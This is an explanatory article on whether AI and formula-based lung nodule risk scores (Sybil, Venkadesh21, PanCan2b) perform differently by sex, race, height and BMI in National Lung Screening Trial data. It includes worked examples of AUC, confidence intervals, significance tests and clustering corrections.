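# Do AI lung nodule risk scores work less well for some groups? Sex, ethnicity and body-mass index in screening data

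## Lung cancer screening, nodule risk scores and the AUC

Lung cancer kills more adults worldwide than any other cancer, and most patients learn late that they have it. *The National Lung Screening Trial*, a paper on the design of a large US study, reports that close to 70% of patients live at least five more years if surgeons remove the tumour at stage IA, when it is small and has not spread. Fewer than 5% live that long once the cancer has reached other organs. Screening means looking for the disease in people without symptoms, in the hope of finding it while surgery can still cure it.

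Lung cancer screening usually uses low-dose computed tomography (LDCT), a chest scan that builds a three-dimensional picture of the lungs from X-rays at a reduced dose of radiation. Radiologists mostly find nodules on these scans, which are small spots in the lung. The great majority are harmless, often tiny lymph nodes or scars from old infections. Size is the best single clue to whether a nodule is cancer. *Minimally invasive biomarkers for triaging lung nodules* gives the chance of cancer as 1% for nodules under 6 mm across and 64% for those over 20 mm. Many nodules fall between these sizes, and for those a radiologist could use a better estimate of the risk.

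Researchers have built models that estimate how likely a lung nodule is to be cancer. Some are AI systems that analyze the scan itself and others are short formulas, but all of them return a risk score from 0 to 1. Their measured accuracy differs between men and women, between Black and White participants, and between heavier and lighter people, though often only slightly. How to interpret these differences depends a good deal on whose scans the researchers used and on what they mean by accuracy.

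### The trial that supplied the scans

Developers trained or tested most of these models on scans from a single study, the National Lung Screening Trial (NLST). *Reduced Lung-Cancer Mortality with Low-Dose Computed Tomographic Screening* (National Lung Screening Trial Research Team, 2011) describes how 33 US medical centres enrolled 53,454 people between August 2002 and April 2004. Participants were 55 to 74 years old and had smoked at least 30 pack-years (a pack-year is 20 cigarettes a day for a year). Former smokers had to have quit within the previous 15 years. The centres excluded anyone with an earlier lung cancer, a chest CT in the previous 18 months, or warning signs such as coughing up blood. They randomly assigned 26,722 people to LDCT and 26,732 to chest X-rays, and offered everyone three yearly examinations.

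Each participant filled in a questionnaire at entry. The National Cancer Institute's *Trial Summary* lists sex, age, race, height, weight, education, occupation and smoking history among the questionnaire's items, so researchers can sort the scans by group and calculate body-mass index (weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres). Participants reported their own race. In the LDCT arm, 41% were women, 90.9% were White and 4.5% (1,195 people) were Black. Participants were younger and better educated than Americans who met the same age and smoking criteria, and more of them had already quit smoking.

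By January 2009, 356 people in the LDCT arm had died of lung cancer, against 443 in the X-ray arm, a 20% lower rate. The trial team calculated that 320 people had to be screened with LDCT to prevent one death, and *Updates in Lung Cancer Screening* gives a similar figure, 303, from longer follow-up. The same review reports a 24% reduction in lung cancer deaths in the European NELSON trial, which judged nodules by their growth in volume.

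The drawback was the number of false alarms. Radiologists generally called a scan positive if it showed a non-calcified nodule of 4 mm or more. Over three rounds they called 18,146 scans positive, but only 649 of these led to a diagnosis of lung cancer, and the other 96.4% were false alarms. About half of the positive scans with complete records led to another chest CT. After 457 of the false alarms, or under 3%, doctors went on to surgery, a needle biopsy or a bronchoscopy (a camera passed down the airway), with surgery in 164 cases. Complications were rare, but hundreds of people without lung cancer still had invasive procedures.

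False negatives were less common than false positives but more serious. Doctors diagnosed 44 cancers after a negative LDCT scan, and 32% of those had already spread to distant organs, compared with 13% of the cancers that followed a positive scan. Some of that difference comes from tumour biology rather than oversight, because a third of the 44 were small-cell carcinomas, an aggressive type that the trial seldom caught early by any method. A good risk score would let radiologists call back far fewer people for false alarms, of which there were 17,497, without adding to the 44 cancers diagnosed after a negative scan.

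### Models that choose people and models that score scans

Some risk models are used before anyone has a scan. These equations use age, smoking history and similar personal facts to estimate who is at high enough risk to invite for screening. PLCOm2012 is a well-known example, and the NLST's entry rule is a cruder tool for the same purpose. An invitation rule that works badly for some group is a serious problem because it decides who gets screened at all, but it is a separate problem from a scan model that misjudges people already in the programme.

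Scan models are used after that. *Pulmonary nodules*, a recent review, describes nodule-level models as a guide to whether to watch, biopsy or operate on a nodule that a radiologist has found. *Fairness Evaluation of Risk Estimation Models for Lung Cancer Screening* (Gaur, Vitale and colleagues, 2025) compared the scan models PanCan2b, Venkadesh21 and Sybil across demographic groups. These three models use very different amounts of the scan.

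PanCan2b is the simplest. It is one version of what radiologists call the Brock model, which McWilliams and colleagues published in 2013 from 7,008 nodules in 2,537 participants of a Canadian screening study. It is a logistic regression, meaning that it adds up weighted facts and converts the sum to a probability *p*:

log( *p* / (1 − *p*) ) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …

Each *x* is a fact about the person, the scan or the nodule, and each *b* is its weight, estimated from the Canadian data. *Malignancy risk estimation of pulmonary nodules in screening CTs* lists the inputs: sex, age, lung cancer in a parent or sibling, emphysema (lung damage, usually from smoking), the number of other nodules, and the nodule's longest diameter, type, location and spiculation (spiky edges). The model treats emphysema as present or absent, regardless of severity. Gaur and colleagues report a weight for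 age of 0.0287 a year, so ten extra years multiply the odds of cancer by about 1.33 with everything else equal. The model also adds a fixed amount for women.

Anyone can check that sum by hand, which may help explain why doctors use it so widely. According to *Rationale for the Nodule Management Protocol*, which explains the rules of Australia's screening programme, the PanCan model is included in the British Thoracic Society's guideline, England's lung health checks and the American reporting system, Lung-RADS. The model does not account for growth, one of the more telling signs of cancer, so the Australian programme does not use it when a person has an earlier scan for comparison.

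Venkadesh21 is a neural network, a program that learns its own features from examples. Venkadesh and colleagues trained it on 16,077 NLST nodules, 1,249 of them malignant (*Deep Learning for Malignancy Risk Estimation of Pulmonary Nodules*, 2021). Someone must first supply the nodule's coordinates. The program then cuts a 50 mm cube from the scan around that point and resamples it to 64 pixels per side, as a diagram in Medical Xpress' *AI predicts lung cancer risk* (2021) shows. Two types of network process the cube, one using nine flat slices through it and the other using the whole volume. The program averages the outputs of 20 trained networks, ten of each type, and adjusts the result to behave more like a probability. It does not use age, sex, smoking history or anything outside the cube. The developers' fact sheet, Grand Challenge's *Pulmonary Nodule Malignancy Prediction*, restricts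 the model to research use.

*Sybil* (2023), by Mikhael and colleagues, presents a model built on NLST data that estimates lung cancer risk from the whole scan and does not score individual nodules. It needs no coordinates or clinical facts and can run in the background at a radiologist's workstation. *Role of sex in lung cancer risk prediction* explains that the software picks the scan's thinnest set of cross-sections and returns six cumulative risks, for lung cancer within one year, within two, and so on up to six. A three-dimensional network condenses the scan into features. One layer then keeps the strongest signal, another learns which slices and regions deserve the most weight, and a final layer turns both into the yearly risks. During training, the developers also showed the network which lung held the cancer and, where they had one, a box drawn around it, but a doctor using Sybil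 doesn't need to supply either. All of the training scans came from current or former smokers because the NLST admitted nobody else, a point Mikhael made to MIT News.

A formula and a deep learning model can give very different risk scores for the same nodule. Healthcare in Europe's *Lung cancer screening* reproduces the scan of a 74-year-old man with a 9.7 mm nodule that proved to be a squamous-cell carcinoma. A deep learning model gave it a risk of 32.3%, and the PanCan formula gave it 3.2%. The scan accompanied news of the deep learning model's success, so it is a chosen example and is weak evidence of which method is better on average.

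Gaur and colleagues compared the models scan by scan. Sybil scores whole scans, but Venkadesh21 and PanCan2b score individual nodules, so for those two they used the highest nodule score in each scan. For Sybil they used the one-year risk, because the other two models estimate whether cancer is already present.

### The AUC, counted by hand

The usual measure of how well a risk score works is the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen cancer case has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-cancer case.

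Suppose a model has scored seven people. Two have cancer, with scores of 0.30 and 0.08. Five do not, with scores of 0.02, 0.04, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20. That makes 2 × 5 = 10 pairs. The cancer at 0.30 outscores all five benign cases. The cancer at 0.08 outscores three of them and loses to 0.10 and 0.20. So the model ranks 8 of 10 pairs correctly and its AUC is 0.8. Guessing would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. (A tie counts as half.)

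For a given set of cases, the AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving all seven scores leaves it at 0.8, although the model now puts everyone's risk at half what it was. The AUC also depends on which cases are in the test. Without the benign case at 0.20, the same model ranks 7 of 8 pairs correctly, for an AUC of 0.875. The same thing happens with real scans. Grand Challenge lists two subsets of a Danish screening trial, each with 59 malignant nodules and a little under 120 benign ones, and Venkadesh21 has an AUC of 0.96 on one and 0.86 on the other.

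A model's AUC also depends on what it has to predict. Mikhael and colleagues report that Sybil's one-year AUC was 0.92 on NLST scans held back from training, 0.86 at Massachusetts General Hospital and 0.94 at a hospital in Taiwan whose patients included people who had never smoked. A later Korean study, covered by Diagnostic Imaging (2025), found an AUC of 0.91 at one year and 0.74 at six years. Among its heavy smokers, the AUC was 0.94 for cancers already visible on the scan and 0.70 for future cancers. Detecting a visible tumour is easier than predicting a future one, and a one-year AUC probably reflects detection more than prediction.

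Separate AUCs for women and men compare the scores of people with cancer only with those of people of the same sex without cancer. A model could therefore add 0.1 to every man's score without changing either AUC, even though many more healthy men would be called back for another scan.

### Thresholds, and how far to trust a number

To act on a score, a clinic needs a threshold at or above which it takes extra action. The International Lung Screening Trial, for instance, uses PanCan2b with a threshold of 6%. People at or above 6% have another scan after three months, and those below it wait a year or two. A threshold's sensitivity is the share of cancers it flags, and its specificity is the share of non-cancers it doesn't flag.

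In the seven-person example, a threshold of 0.06 flags both cancers and two of the five benign cases, so sensitivity is 100% and specificity is 60%. A threshold of 0.15 flags one cancer and one benign case, which raises specificity to 80% but lowers sensitivity to 50%. The AUC summarises this trade-off across all thresholds, so it doesn't show the sensitivity or specificity at the threshold a clinic uses. The halved scores also have an AUC of 0.8, but with them a threshold of 0.06 misses one of the two cancers. If the original scores belonged to one group of patients and the halved scores to another, the AUCs would match, but a clinic using 0.06 would catch every cancer in the first group and only half of them in the second.

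Gaur and colleagues used their NLST test scans to find the thresholds at which each model reached 90% sensitivity or 90% specificity.

| Model | Threshold for 90% sensitivity | Threshold for 90% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Sybil (year 1) | 0.003 | 0.058 |
| Venkadesh21 | 0.049 | 0.222 |
| PanCan2b | 0.015 | 0.165 |

All three models give scores between 0 and 1, but the same score evidently does not mean the same thing in each. A cut-off of 0.06 is strict for Sybil, with about nine in ten non-cancers scoring below it. For Venkadesh21 it is lenient, and produces almost as many false positives as the cut-off that catches 90% of cancers.

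Each of these figures comes from a limited number of people, and a different sample would have given a different figure. Researchers express this uncertainty with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that, if they repeated the study many times, about 95 in 100 of the ranges would contain the true value. *Potential added value of an AI software with prediction of malignancy* gives a small example, from nodules that doctors had found by chance and not in screening. With a threshold of 5%, the Brock model flagged 10 of 11 malignant nodules and left 22 of 34 benign ones unflagged. Another 36 nodules had no settled diagnosis and were excluded. Sensitivity was therefore 91%, with an interval from 59% to 100%. The interval is wide because sensitivity is calculated only from the malignant nodules, and there were just 11, so including more benign nodules would not narrow it.

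Researchers often use the bootstrap to get such an interval. They draw a new test set at random from the old one, allowing repeats, and recompute the figure. They do this many times (1,000 for Gaur and colleagues) and see how widely the results spread.

The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference between two groups at least as large as the one in the data, if the model really performed equally well for both. Researchers conventionally call a difference statistically significant when this probability is under 5%, written p < 0.05. A p-value of 0.03 does not mean that the difference has a 97% chance of being real, and it does not show whether the difference is big enough to matter to a patient. A high p-value does not show that the model performs equally well for both groups, because with few cancers even a large difference can easily fall short of statistical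 significance.

### Gap, disparity, unfair bias

Writers on fairness in medical AI often use these words interchangeably, and this causes much of the disagreement.

A gap is any measured difference in a model's performance between two groups, whatever its cause. In Gaur and colleagues' test, for example, Sybil's AUC was 0.88 for women and 0.81 for men. A gap counts as a disparity only if it is larger than chance would readily produce and remains among similar patients, cancers and benign nodules. A test set in which the men happen to have harder cases will show a gap even if the model gives identical cases the same score.

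A performance gap between groups is often due to a confounder, a factor that differs between the groups and itself affects the score or the risk of cancer. Suppose that lighter participants have emphysema more often, and that the lung damage makes a cancer harder to distinguish from the surrounding tissue. The model will then perform worse for lighter people even though their weight has no direct effect. The gap can still harm them, but the remedy would be a model that works better on lungs with emphysema.

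An unfair bias is a disparity that someone has judged to be wrong because it harms a group without a clinical reason, and no statistic can settle that judgment alone. Gaur and colleagues take their standard from JustEFAB, an ethical framework for machine learning in medicine that McCradden and colleagues published in 2023. Under this framework, a bias is ethically significant when it would systematically worsen a group's treatment because of who its members are rather than what they clinically need. Risk scores can cause harm by being too high, which sends healthy people for scans and biopsies, or too low, which leaves a cancer to grow.

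Gaur and colleagues use the word disparity more broadly, for any difference that passes their statistical test. They then check clinical factors that might account for the difference, and regard whatever those factors cannot explain as potentially unfair. The weakness of this method is that a confounder missing from the NLST's records will look like unfairness. All three models raised more false alarms among participants over 61 than among younger ones, but Gaur and colleagues did not look further for confounders because age is an established risk factor for cancer. That is a reasonable judgement, though a healthy 70-year-old who has an unnecessary biopsy might disagree.

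## Gaps measured in the National Lung Screening Trial

Gaur and colleagues calculated AUCs for all three models on the same scans before looking for clinical explanations. These figures show how large the gaps are and how many cancers each gap is based on.

### The test set

Neural networks usually do better on scans they were trained on than on new ones, so a fair test has to leave out their training scans. Sybil and Venkadesh21 were both trained on NLST scans. Gaur and colleagues started from the 10,183 scans in Venkadesh21's dataset and removed the 4,271 used to train Sybil. They got scores for all but one of the remaining 5,912, leaving a test set of 5,911 scans from 3,492 people.

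Venkadesh21's developers also trained it on these scans. They split their data into ten parts, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, and repeated this until each part had been the test set once. Gaur and colleagues took each scan's score from the round that left that scan out of training. This makes the test fair, although each score comes from only a fraction of the 20 networks that the published model averages.

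About one in six of the scans (947) came from Sybil's development set, which developers typically use to choose between versions of a model while they build it. Sybil may do a little better on those scans than on scans not used to build it. PanCan2b does not have this problem because its weights come from Canadian participants.

Gaur and colleagues' test counts a scan as malignant if the person received a lung cancer diagnosis, which gave 581 malignant scans (about one in ten) and 5,330 benign ones. Sybil's developers instead labelled scans by the number of days between the scan and the diagnosis. A scan taken three years before a diagnosis is therefore negative for Sybil's one-year score under their rule, but malignant in Gaur and colleagues' test. Every scan in this test also shows at least one nodule that a reader could locate, whereas many scans in the developers' dataset show none. Both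 differences probably make the test harder for Sybil. Its one-year AUC was 0.92 on its developers' NLST test scans, and here it is 0.84 for White participants, who supplied 93% of the scans.

Almost every group's share of the test set is within two percentage points of its share of each network's training set. The results therefore show how the models perform on people similar to those they were trained on, which is usually the easiest case.

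### How the groups were formed

Some of the groups came directly from the questionnaire. The NLST records have two categories for sex. For race, Gaur and colleagues compared 5,523 scans from White participants with 188 from Black participants. They left out the other 200 scans, which came from people who gave another race, more than one race or none.

Measurements such as age and height have no natural groups, so Gaur and colleagues had to choose cut-offs. For most, they used the NLST median: 61 years for age, 68 inches (173 cm) for height and 180 pounds (82 kg) for weight. For BMI they used 25, where the World Health Organization's overweight range begins, which is about 75 kg for someone 173 cm tall. They split education at a high school diploma or its equivalent.

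Splitting BMI into two groups at 25 is simple, but it discards information. It puts BMIs of 26 and 40 in the same group and separates 24.9 from 25.1. A model that did badly only for very heavy people could easily show no gap between the two groups.

For each split, Gaur and colleagues calculated the AUC within each group and tested the difference with Hanley and McNeil's 1982 method, which accounts for the number of malignant and benign scans in each group.

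### The AUCs

The table gives each group's AUC, with its 95% confidence interval in brackets, and the p-value for each comparison. The Sybil figures are for its one-year score.

| Group | Malignant scans | Sybil | Venkadesh21 | PanCan2b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 244 | 0.88 (0.86–0.90) | 0.89 (0.87–0.91) | 0.78 (0.75–0.81) |
| Men | 337 | 0.81 (0.78–0.84) | 0.89 (0.87–0.91) | 0.79 (0.76–0.81) |
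| *p-value, sex* | | < 0.001 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| White | 530 | 0.84 (0.83–0.86) | 0.89 (0.88–0.91) | 0.78 (0.76–0.80) |
| Black | 28 | 0.83 (0.74–0.90) | 0.82 (0.74–0.89) | 0.75 (0.65–0.83) |
| *p-value, race* | | 0.77 | 0.14 | 0.54 |
| BMI 25 or more | 372 | 0.86 (0.84–0.88) | 0.90 (0.88–0.91) | 0.81 (0.79–0.83) |
| BMI under 25 | 209 | 0.81 (0.78–0.85) | 0.88 (0.85–0.90) | 0.73 (0.70–0.77) |
| *p-value, BMI* | | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.001 |
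| Height 68 inches or less | 314 | 0.87 (0.85–0.89) | 0.89 (0.87–0.91) | 0.79 (0.76–0.81) |
| Height over 68 inches | 267 | 0.80 (0.77–0.83) | 0.88 (0.86–0.91) | 0.78 (0.75–0.80) |
| *p-value, height* | | < 0.001 | 0.67 | 0.71 |

Sybil's performance gap between women and men has one of the two smallest p-values. Sybil gives a randomly chosen benign scan a higher risk score than a randomly chosen malignant one about 12% of the time when both scans are from women, and about 19% of the time when both are from men.

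Sybil ranks men's scans less well than women's, although men supplied 58% of the scans in this test and 59% of Sybil's training scans, including 840 of the 1,444 malignant ones. Fairness researchers usually expect the opposite, because neural networks have tended to be less accurate for groups that supply little of their training data, and those groups have often been women and racial minorities.

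Venkadesh21 was trained on a similar mix, 57% men, and has an AUC of 0.89 for both sexes. Gaur and colleagues chose two models trained on the same trial to allow this kind of comparison. A gap in both would suggest a problem in the data, while a gap in only one would suggest a problem in the way its developers built or trained it. By that reasoning, the sex gap has more to do with Sybil than with the NLST. The comparison is imperfect because Sybil uses the whole chest and Venkadesh21 uses only a small cube around each nodule.

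PanCan2b's AUCs are also nearly equal for women (0.78) and men (0.79), but the model adds a fixed amount for women, which causes more false alarms among them than among men when the same threshold is used for both.

Sybil's gap by height is as large as its gap by sex, with an AUC of 0.87 for shorter participants and 0.80 for taller ones. Men account for 2,621 of the 2,767 scans from people over 68 inches, so these figures alone are not enough to tell whether Sybil does worse on men, on tall people or on both.

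All three models have a lower AUC for people with a BMI under 25. The gap is 0.02 for Venkadesh21, 0.05 for Sybil and 0.08 for PanCan2b, and only PanCan2b's is statistically significant. Sybil's p-value of 0.05 is at the conventional threshold, and Gaur and colleagues treat it as not significant. Since p-values just above and just below the threshold represent nearly the same evidence, it seems fairer to call this gap uncertain than absent.

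Sybil has an AUC of 0.84 for people both above and below 180 pounds. But a tall person has a lower BMI than a short person of the same weight, so Sybil's height gap could explain part of its BMI gap. Height can't explain the BMI gap for PanCan2b, whose AUC is almost the same for short and tall people.

Venkadesh21 has the largest gap by race, with an AUC of 0.89 for White and 0.82 for Black participants (p = 0.14). The gap looks much larger at the cut-off that gave 90% specificity overall, where the model flagged 69% of the malignant scans from White participants and 39% of those from Black participants. Sybil and PanCan2b have smaller AUC gaps by race, of 0.01 and 0.03.

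Gaur and colleagues also compared AUCs by age and education and found no significant gap for any model, though PanCan2b came close, with 0.81 for participants aged 61 or under and 0.76 for older ones (p = 0.05). Of their 21 AUC comparisons (seven splits for each of three models), three had a p-value clearly below 0.05: Sybil's by sex and by height, and PanCan2b's by BMI.

### How few cancers there are in some groups

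Sybil's gap between women and men and Venkadesh21's gap between White and Black participants are both 0.07, but the p-value is below 0.001 for the first and 0.14 for the second. Most of the difference in p-values comes from the number of cancers. The comparison by sex uses 244 malignant scans from women and 337 from men, while the comparison by race uses 530 from one group and 28 from the other.

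The AUC is the average, across malignant scans, of the share of benign scans that each one outscores. With 28 malignant scans, a single scan can move the AUC by up to 1/28, or 0.036. If Venkadesh21 had ranked two of them below every benign scan instead of above them all, that alone would produce a gap of 0.07. Among White participants, it would take about 37 such scans to lower the AUC by the same amount.

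| Group | Malignant scans | Benign scans | Most that one malignant scan can change the AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 530 | 4,993 | 0.002 |
| Black | 28 | 160 | 0.036 |
| Native American | 8 | 15 | 0.125 |
| Asian | 6 | 66 | 0.167 |
| More than one race | 6 | 59 | 0.167 |
| Native Hawaiian | 1 | 17 | 1 |
| Hispanic or Latino, any race | 4 | 94 | 0.25 |

The number of people may be even smaller, because each person could have up to three yearly scans. 28 malignant scans could come from as few as ten people, and eight could come from as few as three.

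The AUC estimates for Black participants are imprecise. Venkadesh21's interval runs from 0.74 to 0.89, so the model might rank their scans about as well as those of White participants, or much worse. Sybil's AUC is nearly equal for the two groups, but its estimate of 0.83 for Black participants has a similarly wide interval, from 0.74 to 0.90, which is compatible with a true gap of several points in either direction.

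The NLST records list ethnicity separately from race, as Hispanic or Latino, or not. Gaur and colleagues give no AUC by ethnicity. One could be calculated from the 4 malignant and 94 benign scans of Hispanic patients, but it would be almost no guide to how well a model works for Hispanic patients in general. If a model ranked three of the four malignant scans above every benign one, the AUC could be anywhere from 0.75 to 1, depending on the fourth.

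The shortage stems from who joined the trial. *Association of Inclusion of More Black Individuals in Lung Cancer Screening* reports 935 Hispanic participants among the 53,452 people in the NLST, or 1.7%, and only a small minority of any group develops lung cancer. Gaur and colleagues give the same reason for not testing the models on Asian, Native American and Native Hawaiian participants. In practice, researchers looking for racial or ethnic gaps in these models can use NLST data only to compare White with Black participants.

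### Other results for Sybil in the same trial

Sybil's developers had already looked for gaps in their own NLST test set of 6,282 scans. Massachusetts General Hospital's *New AI Tool Predicts Six-Year Lung Cancer Risk* reports similar accuracy regardless of sex, age and smoking history. Gaur and colleagues acknowledge that this analysis found no difference between men and women in one-year AUC, and neither did *Role of sex in lung cancer risk prediction*, which used screening scans from two American hospitals.

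Sybil therefore has a clear sex gap in one analysis of scans from the trial and none in another. The two test sets share only 757 scans. Gaur and colleagues' set includes only scans with nodules and counts cancers that appeared years later, so a gap that occurs mainly in difficult cases might be easier to detect there than in the developers' set. This is a guess, but it would fit Sybil's lower overall performance in the newer test.

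For race, the disagreement is in the opposite direction. Gaur and colleagues found no racial gap for Sybil, and they write that the developers' AUCs by race do not fully match this finding. But the developers' test set had only five malignant scans from Black participants, so each one could move the AUC for that group by as much as 0.2. That AUC is too imprecise to confirm or contradict the finding.

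A more recent analysis shows how unstable such figures are. In *A hybrid computer vision model to predict lung cancer in diverse populations* (2026), Zakkar, Perwaiz and colleagues reran Sybil on the NLST test participants while building a model that adds clinical facts to Sybil's score. They report results by race for all six of Sybil's yearly predictions.

| Cancer within | AUC, White (malignant scans) | AUC, Black (malignant scans) |
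|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.918 (139) | 0.991 (1) |
| 2 years | 0.853 (234) | 0.930 (4) |
| 3 years | 0.803 (327) | 0.851 (6) |
| 4 years | 0.774 (424) | 0.719 (8) |
| 5 years | 0.760 (522) | 0.716 (8) |
| 6 years | 0.752 (567) | 0.700 (8) |

The one-year AUC of 0.991 for Black participants comes from a single malignant scan, which scored higher than about 287 of 290 benign ones. Sybil appears to do better for Black participants up to the third year and worse from the fourth, when the number of malignant scans rises from six to eight.

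Even the count of eight malignant scans is probably too high. The analysis covers 11,980 sets of images from 2,328 people, who can have had at most 6,984 screening visits. Many of the sets must therefore be repeat versions of the same scan, processed with different settings. The eight may well be the five that Gaur and colleagues count, with some included twice.

Zakkar and colleagues recognised that they had too few cancers and tried a different measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, which reflects how many of the scans a model flags actually show cancer. It was significantly lower for Black than for White participants. This doesn't solve the problem, because the one-year figure still depends on a single malignant scan, and the measure also falls when cancer is rarer in a group, as it was among the Black participants in this test set.

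They also checked sex, ethnicity and BMI, and reported a difference only for BMI. Sybil's one-year AUC was 0.94 for people with a BMI under 30 and 0.88 for those at 30 or above. In Gaur and colleagues' data, the lighter participants had the lower AUC. Both results could be true if Sybil works best for people with a BMI between 25 and 30, because a split at 25 puts them in the heavier group and a split at 30 puts them in the lighter one. Alternatively, small numbers could partly explain the gap at 30, since the one-year analysis had only 144 malignant scans across both groups.

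## Sampling error, clustering and repeated tests

The standard error of an AUC measures how far the estimate typically lies from the value that unlimited scans would give. The AUC plus or minus 1.96 standard errors is an approximate 95% confidence interval. Testing for a gap between two groups requires combining the standard errors of their AUCs.

### The standard error of an AUC

The test that Gaur and colleagues used comes from Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curve*. They showed that the standard error depends on little more than the AUC itself and the number of cases. For a group with AUC *A*, *n*₁ malignant scans and *n*₀ benign ones, the variance (the square of the standard error) is

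Var(*A*) = ( *A*(1 − *A*) + (*n*₁ − 1)(*Q*₁ − *A*²) + (*n*₀ − 1)(*Q*₂ − *A*²) ) / (*n*₁*n*₀)

*Q*₁ is the chance that two randomly chosen malignant scans both outscore the same benign scan, and *Q*₂ is the chance that one malignant scan outscores two benign ones. Their exact values depend on how a model spreads its scores. Hanley and McNeil assumed an exponential distribution, which gives two short formulas:

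*Q*₁ = *A* / (2 − *A*)  and  *Q*₂ = 2*A*² / (1 + *A*)

Real risk scores are rarely exponential, but Hanley and McNeil found that the standard error hardly changed when they repeated the calculation with bell-shaped and gamma distributions. For AUCs of about 0.8 or more, the exponential assumption gave slightly larger standard errors than the others, so it is conservative.

The seven-person example has an AUC of 0.8 from two cancers and five benign cases. The formula gives a variance of (0.16 + 0.027 + 0.284) / 10 = 0.047 and a standard error of 0.22. The 95% interval would run from 0.37 to 1.23, although no AUC can exceed 1. Hanley and McNeil recommend an asymmetric interval when a model misranks very few pairs, because the estimates then have a longer tail towards 0.5.

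In a screening test set, the third term accounts for nearly all the variance. For Sybil's AUC among women, it accounts for 97%. With thousands of benign scans, *n*₀ almost cancels out of this term, leaving roughly (*Q*₂ − *A*²) / *n*₁. Doubling the number of benign scans would therefore barely narrow the interval, and halving the standard error would take about four times as many malignant scans.

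### Two gaps, tested

Women and men are separate groups of participants, as are Black and White participants, so the sampling errors in the two AUCs are independent. The standard error of the gap between the AUCs is therefore the square root of the sum of their variances. Dividing the gap by its standard error gives *z*, and a *z* above 1.96 or below −1.96 corresponds to p < 0.05.

Venkadesh21 had an AUC of 0.82 for Black participants, from 28 malignant and 160 benign scans. The formula gives a variance of (0.148 + 27 × 0.0225 + 159 × 0.0665) / 4,480 = 0.00253, so the standard error is 0.050. For White participants, the AUC was 0.89, from 530 malignant and 4,993 benign scans, and the standard error is 0.009. The gap of 0.07 has a standard error of 0.051, nearly all of it from the smaller group, which gives a *z* of 1.37 and a p-value of about 0.17. Gaur and colleagues report a p-value of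 0.14, and the rounding of the published AUCs to two decimals is enough to account for the difference between the two p-values.

The 95% interval for this gap runs from about −0.03 to 0.17, so the data show neither a disparity nor the absence of one.

Sybil's gap by sex is also 0.07. The standard errors are 0.0144 for women and 0.0146 for men, which gives a standard error of 0.0205 for the gap. So *z* is 3.4, p is about 0.0006, and the interval runs from 0.03 to 0.11. If the scans were independent, chance alone would rarely produce this gap, but its size remains uncertain because the top of the interval is nearly four times the bottom.

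Sybil's gap by sex is significant and Venkadesh21's is not, but showing that the two gaps differ requires a separate test. Venkadesh21's gap is close to zero, with a standard error of 0.018. The two gaps differ by 0.07, and if they were independent, this difference would have a standard error of 0.027 and a p-value of about 0.01.

Both models scored the same scans, however, so their errors are probably correlated and the true standard error is probably smaller. *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves derived from the same cases* (1983) gives a correction for comparing two models on the same scans. The correction doesn't apply when comparing one model's performance in two groups of people, because the groups have no scans in common.

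### DeLong's test and the bootstrap

DeLong's test, which dates from 1988, uses the scores themselves, without the exponential assumption. In the seven-person example, the cancer at 0.30 outscores all of the benign cases and the cancer at 0.08 outscores 60% of them. The variance of those two shares is 0.08, and dividing by the two cancers gives 0.04. The share of cancers that outscore each benign case is 1 for three of the benign cases and 0.5 for the other two. The variance of those five shares is 0.075, and dividing by the five benign cases gives 0.015. The total is 0.055, so the standard error is 0.23, close to the 0.22 from Hanley and McNeil's formula.

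Hanley and McNeil's formula estimates the standard error of an AUC from the AUC itself and the numbers of cases with and without cancer, so anyone can recheck a published comparison with a calculator. DeLong's test requires every individual risk score.

The bootstrap makes no assumption about how the scores are distributed, but it treats the sample as representative of the population, and a sample with very few cancers represents it poorly. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) uses DeLong's test to compare each subgroup with everyone outside it. It computes confidence intervals from 1,000 bootstrap resamples within each subgroup, skipping any resample that has only cancers or only non-cancers. In a group like the NLST's Native Hawaiian participants, with one malignant scan among 18, about 36% of resamples would contain no cancer. In the rest, every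 cancer would be a copy of the same scan, so the interval would not reflect how the model scores other cancers.

The uncertainty around the racial gap depends somewhat on the method used to estimate it. Gaur and colleagues' bootstrap interval for Venkadesh21 among Black participants runs from 0.74 to 0.89, which implies a standard error of about 0.038 instead of the formula's 0.050. With the smaller standard error, the gap would have an interval of roughly −0.01 to 0.15 and a p-value of about 0.07. The formula is a little cautious, and bootstrap intervals tend to be slightly too narrow in small samples, so the true standard error may lie between the two. Under either method, the interval includes both zero and a gap of 0.14.

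### Several scans from one person

All of these calculations treat each scan as a separate piece of evidence. The 5,911 scans in the test set came from 3,492 people, an average of 1.69 each. Two scans of one person taken a year apart will often show the same nodule, and a model that misjudges the first scan will probably misjudge the second.

Statisticians call this clustering, and it arises wherever researchers measure the same unit repeatedly. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices*, a survey of patients grouped by doctor's practice, gives the general rule that ignoring clusters makes confidence intervals too narrow and p-values too small. The effective sample size ranges from the number of clusters, when members of a cluster are identical, to close to the number of observations, when they are no more alike than members of different clusters.

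The usual correction for clustering multiplies the variance by the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the average number of observations in a cluster and *ρ* is the correlation between them. *Comparison of an AI-enabled single-lead ECG monitor and point-of-care testing for detecting intradialytic hypokalemia* had 231 potassium measurements from 29 dialysis patients, about eight each, with a correlation of 0.262. The design effect was 2.82, so the 231 measurements gave as much information as about 82 independent ones.

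Lung screening has far fewer repeats per person. If every person had 1.69 scans and those scans were perfectly correlated, the design effect would be 1.69 and the standard error would be multiplied by its square root, 1.30. The interval for Sybil's sex gap would then be 0.02 to 0.12, and the p-value would rise from about 0.0006 to about 0.009.

This is a rough illustration. Scans a year apart are not identical, which makes the real factor smaller, but nearly all of the variance comes from the malignant scans, and people with cancer may have contributed more than 1.69 scans each, which would make it larger. In the worst possible case, with three identical scans from every person, the standard error would grow by a factor of 1.73 and p would be about 0.049. So clustering alone can substantially weaken the evidence for the sex gap, but it can't easily make the gap look like chance.

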